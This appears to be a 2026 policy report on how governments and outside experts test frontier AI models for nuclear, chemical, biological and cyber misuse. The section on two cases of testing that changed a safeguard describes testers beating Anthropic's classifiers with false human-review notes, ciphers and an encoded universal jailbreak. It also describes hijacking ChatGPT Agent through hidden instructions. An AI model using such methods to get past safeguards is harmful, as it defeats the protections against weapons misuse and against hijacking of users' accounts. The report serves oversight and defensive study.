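Some outside experts doubt that the project reduces the risk of nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an October 2025 WIRED article (Gault, 2025), examined whether it would work. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called Anthropic's promise both a magic trick and security theatre. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal them and the classifier is moot (AI Now Institute, *Anthropic Has a Plan*).

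Her argument also applies to the red-teaming. If NNSA's experts failed to get anything dangerous out of Claude, the model may simply have known too little, in which case the result would be weak evidence about a later model with better training.

A model may be able to produce a secret it has never seen. Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, for example, drew on public sources and interviews. Some secret information has also leaked, and AI companies train their models on much of the internet. A capable model might combine such information or work out what is missing. NNSA is one of the few organisations that could test whether Claude can do this.

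The classifier also assesses what the user is trying to do, so it can help identify someone who spends a week asking for help with a bomb, even if Claude's answers are worthless. This is a reasonable defence of the classifier, though a more modest one than the claim that it keeps Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. Khlaaf's criticism seems right about secrets that the model never learned, but it doesn't make monitoring pointless.

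Another doubt is whether a state seeking a nuclear weapon would benefit much from a chatbot. North Korea tested one in 2006, long before chatbots could have helped. Such a state needs industrial plants and nuclear material, and it can train its own physicists. It is also unlikely to discuss its designs on an American company's service when it can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where Anthropic's classifier could not monitor the conversations.

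Even so, a model might save a state programme time by steering it away from methods that don't work, the kind of help that worried the judge in Morland's case. The programme might also use a model for ordinary engineering, programming or purchasing. Much of that work would never mention weapons, so a classifier that looks for signs of weapons development would probably miss it. The classifier seems best suited to catching careless individuals, who are also the least able to get plutonium or enriched uranium.

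Individuals have a better chance of making a radiological weapon, which spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, than a nuclear one. In Amazon's study, the model's help crossed the company's thresholds only in the radiological field. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA covered both radiological and nuclear risks, but Anthropic describes the indicators only in terms of nuclear weapons. It doesn't say whether the classifier would flag someone planning to steal a radioactive source from a hospital.

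### Other developers, and the dispute of 2026

Anthropic presented the project as something for other companies to copy. In August 2025, it promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. It remains unclear whether another developer has adopted the method or made its own arrangement with NNSA.

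The engineering may well be easy to copy, but NNSA decides who may see the indicators. Anthropic described its method as one for developers to use "in partnership with NNSA", so another company would also need the agency to share the list and check its test results. Large developers can probably arrange this, but it could be much harder for a small company or one outside the United States.

Developers can also test for nuclear risks without this method. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of several companies' tests, reports that subject experts led assessments of biological, radiological and nuclear risks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These experts could have been hired physicists or government scientists, but physicists without clearances couldn't check the details of weapon design.

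The partnership's future became uncertain in 2026. Anthropic had earlier joined the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme to use AI in science, and it listed the nuclear classifier among its "past projects" with the department. The label may have meant only that the two sides had finished building the classifier. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company's dispute with the Defense Department, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026).

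A week later, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson didn't say whether red-teaming counted as a use. President Trump had given agencies six months, until around late August, to phase out the technology.

Anthropic runs the classifier on its own service, so the order could not switch it off. But if NNSA stopped testing Claude, the company would lose its source of new indicators. The existing list of indicators came from tests of earlier models, so it may omit questions that only newer models can answer. Without the agency's experts, Anthropic might not notice these omissions.

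Anthropic's later system cards don't show whether the tests continued. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, lists chemical and biological weapons among the subjects of the company's policy evaluations, but not nuclear weapons. That could reflect a change in policy or in how the company writes its summaries. Anthropic was already leaving the nuclear tests to NNSA in 2025, so the omission is only weak evidence that NNSA had stopped testing.

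NNSA has meanwhile made it easier to use commercial technology with its classified data. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for Restricted Data classified as Secret. An agency spokesperson called it the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation for such data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA intends the system to support the Genesis Mission. FedScoop's report doesn't mention testing commercial models for misuse.

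NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said at the time that the government could no longer take five to seven years to buy technology. Misuse testing has to be even faster. Anthropic replaced Claude 3 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet within months, so an agency that took a year to bring a model into its secure system would be testing a model many users had already stopped using.

### What remains unpublished

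Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has published what NNSA learned about Claude's ability to help with nuclear weapons. They also have not published the indicators, the test prompts, the share of traffic Anthropic monitors, the number of real conversations it has flagged, or what it does about the people responsible.

An attacker could use the indicators to learn which questions to avoid, and the share of traffic might help him judge how many risks he could take. But the number of harmless prompts in the test seems unlikely to help anyone build a bomb, and outsiders could use it to calculate the possible false-alarm rate without having to infer the number from percentages. Anthropic could also publish the error rate of its second step and confirm that it tested the classifier on new prompts.

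Independent checks would be valuable because the Energy Department is Anthropic's customer as well as its partner. According to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise*, Lawrence Livermore, one of the department's nuclear-weapons laboratories, expanded access to Claude to about 10,000 staff in July 2025, a month before the classifier announcement. NNSA and Anthropic therefore both had reasons to want the project to look successful, though this doesn't mean that NNSA was lenient with the company.

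NNSA's main findings are harder to release. If the agency announced that a model had given useful help with weapon design, people might rush to use that model. An adversary would learn very little from an announcement that a model had given no useful help. But if the agency published only these reassuring results, everyone would take its silence about a model to mean that the model had helped.

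## What happens when governments test unreleased models?

NNSA handles nuclear and radiological risks. For most other misuse testing by the US government, developers work with CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department that gets much of its specialist knowledge from other agencies. Developers voluntarily let officials examine a model before its public release, and the officials tell them some of what they find.

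### How CAISI gets the models

CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the agreements gave officials access to major new models before and after release, and covered joint safety assessments and research on reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible improvements.

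CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five. NIST did not explain in the announcement what had changed in the two older agreements. One purpose it gave, helping officials understand how American AI compares with foreign competitors, has little to do with misuse.

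By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which seems a lot for a small office. The number is hard to interpret, though, because it may include assessments made after release, and because a two-day run of automated questions and a two-month attack on a model's safeguards could each count as one evaluation. CAISI also didn't say how many different models it had tested, or how many evaluations led a developer to change something.

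The agreements allow tests in classified settings, but the announcement doesn't show how many of the 40 took place there. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the new companies' models "will be tested in classified environments", which goes further than NIST's wording. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether CAISI usually compares a model's answers with government secrets or mostly runs tests that a private laboratory could run with hired experts.

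### Who supplies the expertise?

CAISI gets much of its specialist help through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The founding members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from four departments besides Commerce:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications and protects government systems
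- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, whose cyber agency, CISA, helps defend civilian government networks
- the health department, through the National Institutes of Health

The taskforce began work in November 2024, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST, which didn't name the new ones. Members lend staff, equipment and knowledge, and work together to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises. This helps with technical questions, since a national laboratory has people who can judge an answer about radiological sources or pathogens. It may help less with intelligence about attackers. Neither the FBI nor the CIA was on the founding list, so a developer who wanted to know which groups are trying to make a weapon would have depended mainly on what NSA and Homeland Security could share.

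Officials from other agencies may take part in CAISI's evaluations and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. It isn't clear whether the developer sees their comments or only CAISI's summary of them.

### What survives of the 2024 memorandum?

The taskforce grew out of the National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden issued on 24 October 2024. He made the U.S. AI Safety Institute the developers' main contact and the lead for voluntary, unclassified tests before release, except those for nuclear risk, which he assigned to the Energy Department. Other agencies were to build classified tests in their own fields, most within four to seven months.

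| Field | Who was to test under the memorandum | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | The Energy Department, mainly through NNSA, with classified and unclassified tests | Energy was a founding member of TRAINS, but in March it was reviewing its use of Anthropic's technology |
| Cyber | NSA for classified tests, the institute for unclassified ones | A new executive order gives NSA the main decision |
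| Biological and chemical | The institute for unclassified tests; Energy, Homeland Security and the institute to plan classified ones | CAISI has helped build a chemistry test, but the new order doesn't cover either field |

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, but that order was separate from the memorandum. On a web page updated in May 2026, NIST still describes the taskforce as carrying out the memorandum, although that sentence dates from 2024. The memorandum may therefore have little force as an instruction, but much of its division of labour continues. CAISI is still the main contact, and NSA now has a larger role in cyber testing than Biden gave it. There is the least public evidence of progress on the planned classified tests for biological and chemical weapons, which developers can't easily build themselves.

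### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified benchmark (a standard set of tasks) for measuring how well AI models can attack computer networks, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered. The agencies had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and, if so, give the government access to it for up to 30 days.

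The order imposes duties only on agencies. Developers don't have to submit a model, wait for a result or fix anything, and the order's testing provisions can't be used to create a licensing requirement. But the US government can pressure companies in other ways. It briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Claude Mythos and Claude Fable models that same month, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

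The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which could be well before the public gets it. The government helps choose these partners, who are supposed to use their early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and hospitals. The framework therefore mainly gives defenders a head start. Officials could use the 30 days to attack the model's safeguards, but the order doesn't call for this.

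An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. The White House had planned to sign it in May but backed out over concerns that it would interfere with innovation, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR also noted that the final version added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people to consult. CAISI is part of Commerce, but the order doesn't name it, so a developer may now deal with CAISI under a separate agreement and with NSA under the framework.

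Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the testers are doing. A benchmark can take a few days, but looking for weaknesses in safeguards is much less predictable. Suppose a good team finds a serious weakness once every ten weeks on average, and is equally likely to find one at any time. The chance that it finds nothing in *t* weeks is *e*^(−*t*/10), which is 28% for 90 days, 65% for 30 days and 82% for 14 days. In this example, the developer would learn very little from a clean result after 30 days about whether a weakness was there.

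The benchmark's secrecy also limits what developers can learn. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Keeping the questions secret prevents companies from training their models on them, but developers can't check whether the questions suit the threat, as with any test that officials write and grade.

On 3 August, a White House official told Reuters that the administration had finalised the tests, but gave no immediate details of what they measure or how the government will report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, which was apparently still confidential.

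The good reasons for hiding the benchmark's questions don't obviously apply to the framework. A small developer deciding whether to take part would want to know how long officials keep a model, who receives the results and what happens when a model crosses the threshold, and an attacker would gain little from learning these details.

At least one company has continued to share its models. On 30 September, Google said it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model, while releasing it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google didn't make clear whether the government's access was under the June framework, its agreement with CAISI or both.

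### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signed document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four commitments at length. Each company is to:

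1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems

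None of these commitments involves a government test. A company could perhaps ask CAISI to be its external evaluator, but it could also hire a private firm. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a method. A private auditor can check that a filter is running and that staff respond to its alerts, but without access to secret information, it would have trouble checking whether the filter is designed to detect the right things. The first commitment doesn't include nuclear weapons among its examples, though the word "like" means it could still cover them.

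The signatories are also a different group from the companies that work with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but didn't sign the Accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord but weren't among the five developers whose agreements CAISI had announced by May.

The signatories accept in the document that turning the commitments into law may make sense "over time". For now, nobody has a stated role in enforcing them. By early November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies keep their promises, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

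### CAISI after the Accord

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a Pentagon technology official. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. If the 120 days started with the announcement, its recommendations are due around 1 February 2027. Clayton oversees all the US intelligence agencies, so he could make it easier for developers to get intelligence about attackers, but the announcement doesn't commit him to doing so.

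CAISI also became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and it was in some trouble by then. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In November, the head of NIST was also running the center. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to alter or play down findings that the industry dislikes. Others argue that it could bring the center more prominence and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

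The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In late 2024, its predecessor and the British institute published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The Claude report found that publicly known methods got past the tested safeguards in most cases. Without such reports from the US government, readers depend more on what developers choose to publish. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), for example, has a section on independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

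Some of the center's work still reaches the public through its partners. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with the center on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could have harmless or harmful uses. Experts chose the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous, and the researchers didn't find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

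That finding is more useful to a developer than the accuracy score because it identifies something the developer can fix. A model that already recognises a risky question needs training on when to refuse, not more knowledge of chemistry. Scale is keeping the test data private so that models can't learn the answers in advance. This creates part of the same problem as a classified benchmark, but Scale can still describe the test and its results publicly.

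### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also depends on voluntary access. In August 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this access "really, really unique" and said only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He also said the government would consider making tests compulsory if circumstances changed.

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It employs AI researchers and specialists in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so it can design many tests without borrowing staff. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it also announced closer links with the security services and other departments. The institute was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and draw on the expertise of the National Cyber Security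 Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The institute also set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

Through its link with the Home Office, UK AISI also works on the use of AI to make sexual images of children, which isn't among the fields NIST listed for TRAINS. The Home Office is responsible for policing and for the law on such images. UK AISI therefore has a partner for almost every kind of misuse that developers test for, although the public knows little about how much secret information these partners share with it.

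UK AISI's access partly depends on what the US government allows. The Washington Times (2026) reported industry concern that the 90-day window in Trump's draft order could stop companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own tests. The final order reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If a foreign institute counts as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer following the framework would give the US government access first, and UK AISI might have less time before release.

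### Two cases in which testing changed a safeguard

The best public evidence that these tests can improve safeguards comes from accounts Anthropic and OpenAI each published in September 2025. Both companies had reason to present the work as a success, but they also disclosed some embarrassing weaknesses.

Anthropic had CAISI and UK AISI attack the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude for help with dangerous weapons. It gave them early versions of the classifiers and several versions of the model, from one with no protection to one with all its safeguards. The testers also got internal documents about how the system worked and could see the classifiers' scores, while an ordinary attacker would see only whether Claude answered. With the scores, the testers could tell when an attack had nearly worked and improve it much faster.

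The testers found that some classifiers let harmful material through if it came with a false note claiming that a human had reviewed it. They also disguised harmful requests with ciphers and character substitutions. Their most serious discovery was a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer many harmful questions. The jailbreak encoded the conversation in a way that the classifiers didn't detect. Anthropic fixed the false-note weakness. It responded to the jailbreak by redesigning part of its safeguards, because similar methods would still have worked if it had patched only that one.

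Anthropic described a continuing collaboration, with frequent contact between its engineers and the testers, but didn't say how long each round lasted. The company fixed particular weaknesses but didn't publish how often the attacks worked before and after the changes, so readers can't tell how much harder Claude became to misuse.

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so the testers had two to three months, much longer than the 30 days in Trump's order. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes and versions of the models that don't refuse requests, as well as the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations for danger. It also switched off individual safeguards so that the testers could attack the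 others one at a time.

Switching off safeguards saves a lot of time. Suppose a harmful request has to get past two independent filters that each stop 90% of attempts. Only 1% of attempts will succeed, so a team that makes 100 attempts will see about one success and learn very little about either filter. With one filter off, about ten of the 100 attempts will succeed, which is enough to look for a pattern. The developer still has to test the filters together afterwards, because an attack that beats one may also beat the other.

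UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. In response, OpenAI changed the product's settings, the way it enforced its policies and the training of its classifiers. OpenAI's account, like Anthropic's, doesn't include success rates from before and after these changes.

CAISI separately tested the security of ChatGPT Agent. It used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after release. It found two software flaws and combined them with hidden instructions that take control of an AI agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The test examined whether an attacker could hijack the product rather than whether a user could get help with a weapon, but it shows how quickly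 a company can respond when testers describe a problem precisely.

### What comes back to the developer

In all these cases, the testers gave the developer enough detail to reproduce the attack. They could do this without revealing government secrets because they were attacking a filter with ciphers, false notes and software flaws. They mainly contributed skill and time. Developers could get some of that from a private company, but they might hesitate to give one an unprotected model and a description of their defences.

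Governments tell developers much less when the test depends on secret knowledge. NNSA gave Anthropic general results and, after about a year, a list of warning signs. Under the June order, agencies can deem it appropriate to tell a company only whether its model is covered. A company told only that its model is covered would probably have to restrict all advanced hacking work, including much that defenders need.

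Governments may also not tell the developer why they chose a test. If officials ask a model about an unusual chemical because a group has been trying to buy it, the question could reveal the investigation. They might ask about a similar chemical instead, or mix the question in with 50 others. The developer would then receive a chemistry score but could not tell that one question mattered more than the others.

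Governments that test several companies' models can also learn things that none of the companies know. A cipher that gets past Anthropic's classifiers may well get past Google's. CAISI could quickly try it on all five developers' models, but it might not be free to tell Google where the cipher came from. The June order requires protections for developers' intellectual property and limits on disclosure, which companies want before they hand over an unreleased model. Officials can partly work around these limits by attacking Google's model themselves and reporting any weakness they find in its safeguards, without mentioning Anthropic.

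## What do biological and chemical experts add to testing?

An AI company can hire virologists without going through a government, but it still has to find enough of them, ask them the right questions and work out what their answers mean for someone with no laboratory experience. It also has to decide how much ordinary science to block along with dangerous science.

### Where developers find experts

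Anthropic assembled a panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to test Claude Mythos 5.1, the model behind its public Claude Fable 5.1. It also used some of its own scientists as red-teamers for the first time. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, helped write all the automated tests about known biological weapons, some of them with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished laboratory data for two more tests.

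Contractors also recruit volunteers for trials. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The contractors Sepal AI and Mercor supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no trial of this kind for the other six developers it compared, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

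Because companies rely on the same few suppliers, each avoids starting from scratch, but they can also share a mistake. If SecureBio misjudges which laboratory problems beginners can't solve, every developer that uses its questions will misjudge them too.

OpenAI worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory that also has a bioscience division. OpenAI provided models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos provided technical expertise and designed the experiments. In OpenAI's announcement, a laboratory official said that a new AI Risks Technical Assessment Group would lead the work. Los Alamos planned to test how well experts could carry out and troubleshoot a safe procedure with GPT-4o. The published pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, instead used employees who had never done such work.

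A pilot cannot support the laboratory's claim, made in its public summary, that the findings show ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good or bad purposes.

OpenAI has also worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed changes to a simple laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. Such a test can show whether a model's ideas are useful when competent people carry them out, but not whether a beginner could use them.

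### Keeping dangerous material out of the tests

Some of the most revealing questions to ask a model are too dangerous to write down, so experts choose safer proxies. The Los Alamos volunteers engineered harmless bacteria to make a protein. Dyno's data came from a type of virus that doesn't cause disease and that doctors use to deliver gene therapies.

Anthropic also ran an exercise with Frontier Design Group in which experts worked on defence instead of attack. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Designing a defence requires much of the same knowledge as designing the disease, and the results don't have to be kept secret. But a defender can discuss the problem openly and ask colleagues for help, so the results probably understate how hard it is to work in secret.

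Researchers then have to decide what to publish. A board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing the largest laboratory trial before authorising its release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence about attackers and the technical obstacles they face stays confidential, and that testing is often too dangerous to carry out. The public evidence therefore mostly covers tasks that resemble the harmful ones, and readers have to trust specialists to judge how similar they are.

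### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these substitutes is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed questions about laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot experiments, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require interpreting an image. The images make the test harder to pass by memorising papers, because much of the skill is recognising what a failed experiment looks like.

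Experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and 21.1% on the questions without images. Guessing on an ordinary four-option quiz would score about 25%, so this test's scoring must be much stricter. The low average doesn't mean that virologists make the wrong decision four times out of five at work.

Recent models do far better. The table gives Anthropic's results before and after it changed the test's software to suit newer models.

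| Test-taker | Original version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Expert average | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 58% |

Changing the software reversed the order of Mythos 5 and Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't consider the difference meaningful, which seems right. On 279 questions, the usual margin of error for a score near 58% is about six points either way, although comparing two models on the same questions narrows it somewhat.

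Anthropic calls a score notable if it reaches the expert average. Every model in the table easily passed that mark, so the test no longer provides reassurance about leading models, though passing it doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. A newer set of questions, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, is more relevant to the threat because it concentrates on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose because of their potential use in weapons, but it still measures knowledge.

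### A trial with 153 beginners

Testing whether beginners can turn such knowledge into results requires putting them in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that did this in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers, and 76 to have access to the internet alone.

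The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks. Three of these (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed a core sequence that resembled building a virus from its genetic code. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. Staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

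Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The result surprised many experts, who had predicted a larger effect, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* by Active Site, which ran the trial.

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to show that the chatbots were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the chatbots could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to succeed. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

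After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. These figures are more informative than the main result, but the analysis was not planned in advance, and the 1.4 estimate is uncertain because the range includes a negative effect.

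Other results also suggested a modest benefit. In the chatbot group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more of the chatbot group reached the stage. These results matter to a developer worried about misuse because an attacker can keep trying after eight weeks.

### How the test and the trial can both be right

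A model can outscore virologists on the VCT and still help a beginner very little. In the test, the model gets a precise question from an expert who has already worked out what is wrong. The beginners in the study had to notice the problem themselves, describe it and judge the reply. A year later, Anthropic's red-teamers similarly reported that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans.

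Sending a photograph can help a beginner who doesn't know the right words. Well over half of the VCT's questions depend on an image, but 40% of the chatbot group never uploaded one. Hong and colleagues didn't find that people who uploaded more images did better at growing cells, so the lack of uploads is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The chatbots also made mistakes that the test might not reveal. For the DNA task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used them placed their first orders sooner but ordered the right items about as often as the other group. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text.

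Low success rates at other stages of a project can hide a large improvement at one stage. Suppose a project has three stages and beginners pass them with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% finish. If a model raises the first chance to 90% and leaves the others unchanged, 9% finish. That nearly doubles the number of successes, but in a trial with 77 people per group, about three more people would finish with the model than without it.

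The trial also reflects the chatbots available in mid-2025, mostly from the generation of OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 was released only two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) complained that testing lags behind the models. This trial is an example, since its results came out six months after the last session.

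### How Anthropic reaches its verdicts

Anthropic divides chemical and biological risks into two threat models. CB-1 covers known weapons. An AI model meets this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or get, and then use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model meets this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

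Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that the company considers notable. It was also generally more capable than earlier models that Anthropic had already put in this category. Experts contributed mainly by writing the tests and supplying the human scores.

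This caution is sensible, but it removes much of the incentive to find out how much a model helps a beginner. Anthropic says that it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards for that threshold are in place. People might then not learn how much the model helps, which they would need to know if the safeguards failed or another company released a similar model without them.

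CB-2 testing depends far more on individual experts. The red-teamers developed attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated its help from 0 (no more than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two of the three chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

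A panel of three can easily miss a view that many chemists hold. If 30% of all qualified chemists would have given the model a 4, there would be a 34% chance that none of the three on the panel did (0.7³). With ten chemists, the chance would fall to about 3%. The split among the three chemists is also a reason for caution, since their average score was 2 but none of them gave the model a 2.

The crop exercise produced more troubling evidence. Two of the five teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that the generalists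 had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge.

That sounds rather like replacing an expert. The teams were only writing plans, though, and CB-2 is about replacing the world's leading specialists, not any competent one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it because the model:

- rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and tended to return to the same design
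- accepted a user's weak question instead of challenging it
- sometimes misrepresented what published papers had concluded
- gave overconfident figures, and plans that ignored limits on space or staff

Automated tests tend to miss faults like these. Anthropic had seen this in July with Claude Opus 5, which matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on many automated tests. In a separate trial, Anthropic asked each model to run a 24-hour protein-design project by itself. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in another, after getting stuck checking its own work. Three runs are very few, but they support Anthropic's view that test scores alone can mislead.

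The red-teamers mostly used an early version of Mythos 5.1 trained without refusals, but it still occasionally refused or underperformed. Anthropic suspects that some of the faults were worse in that version than in the final model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence.

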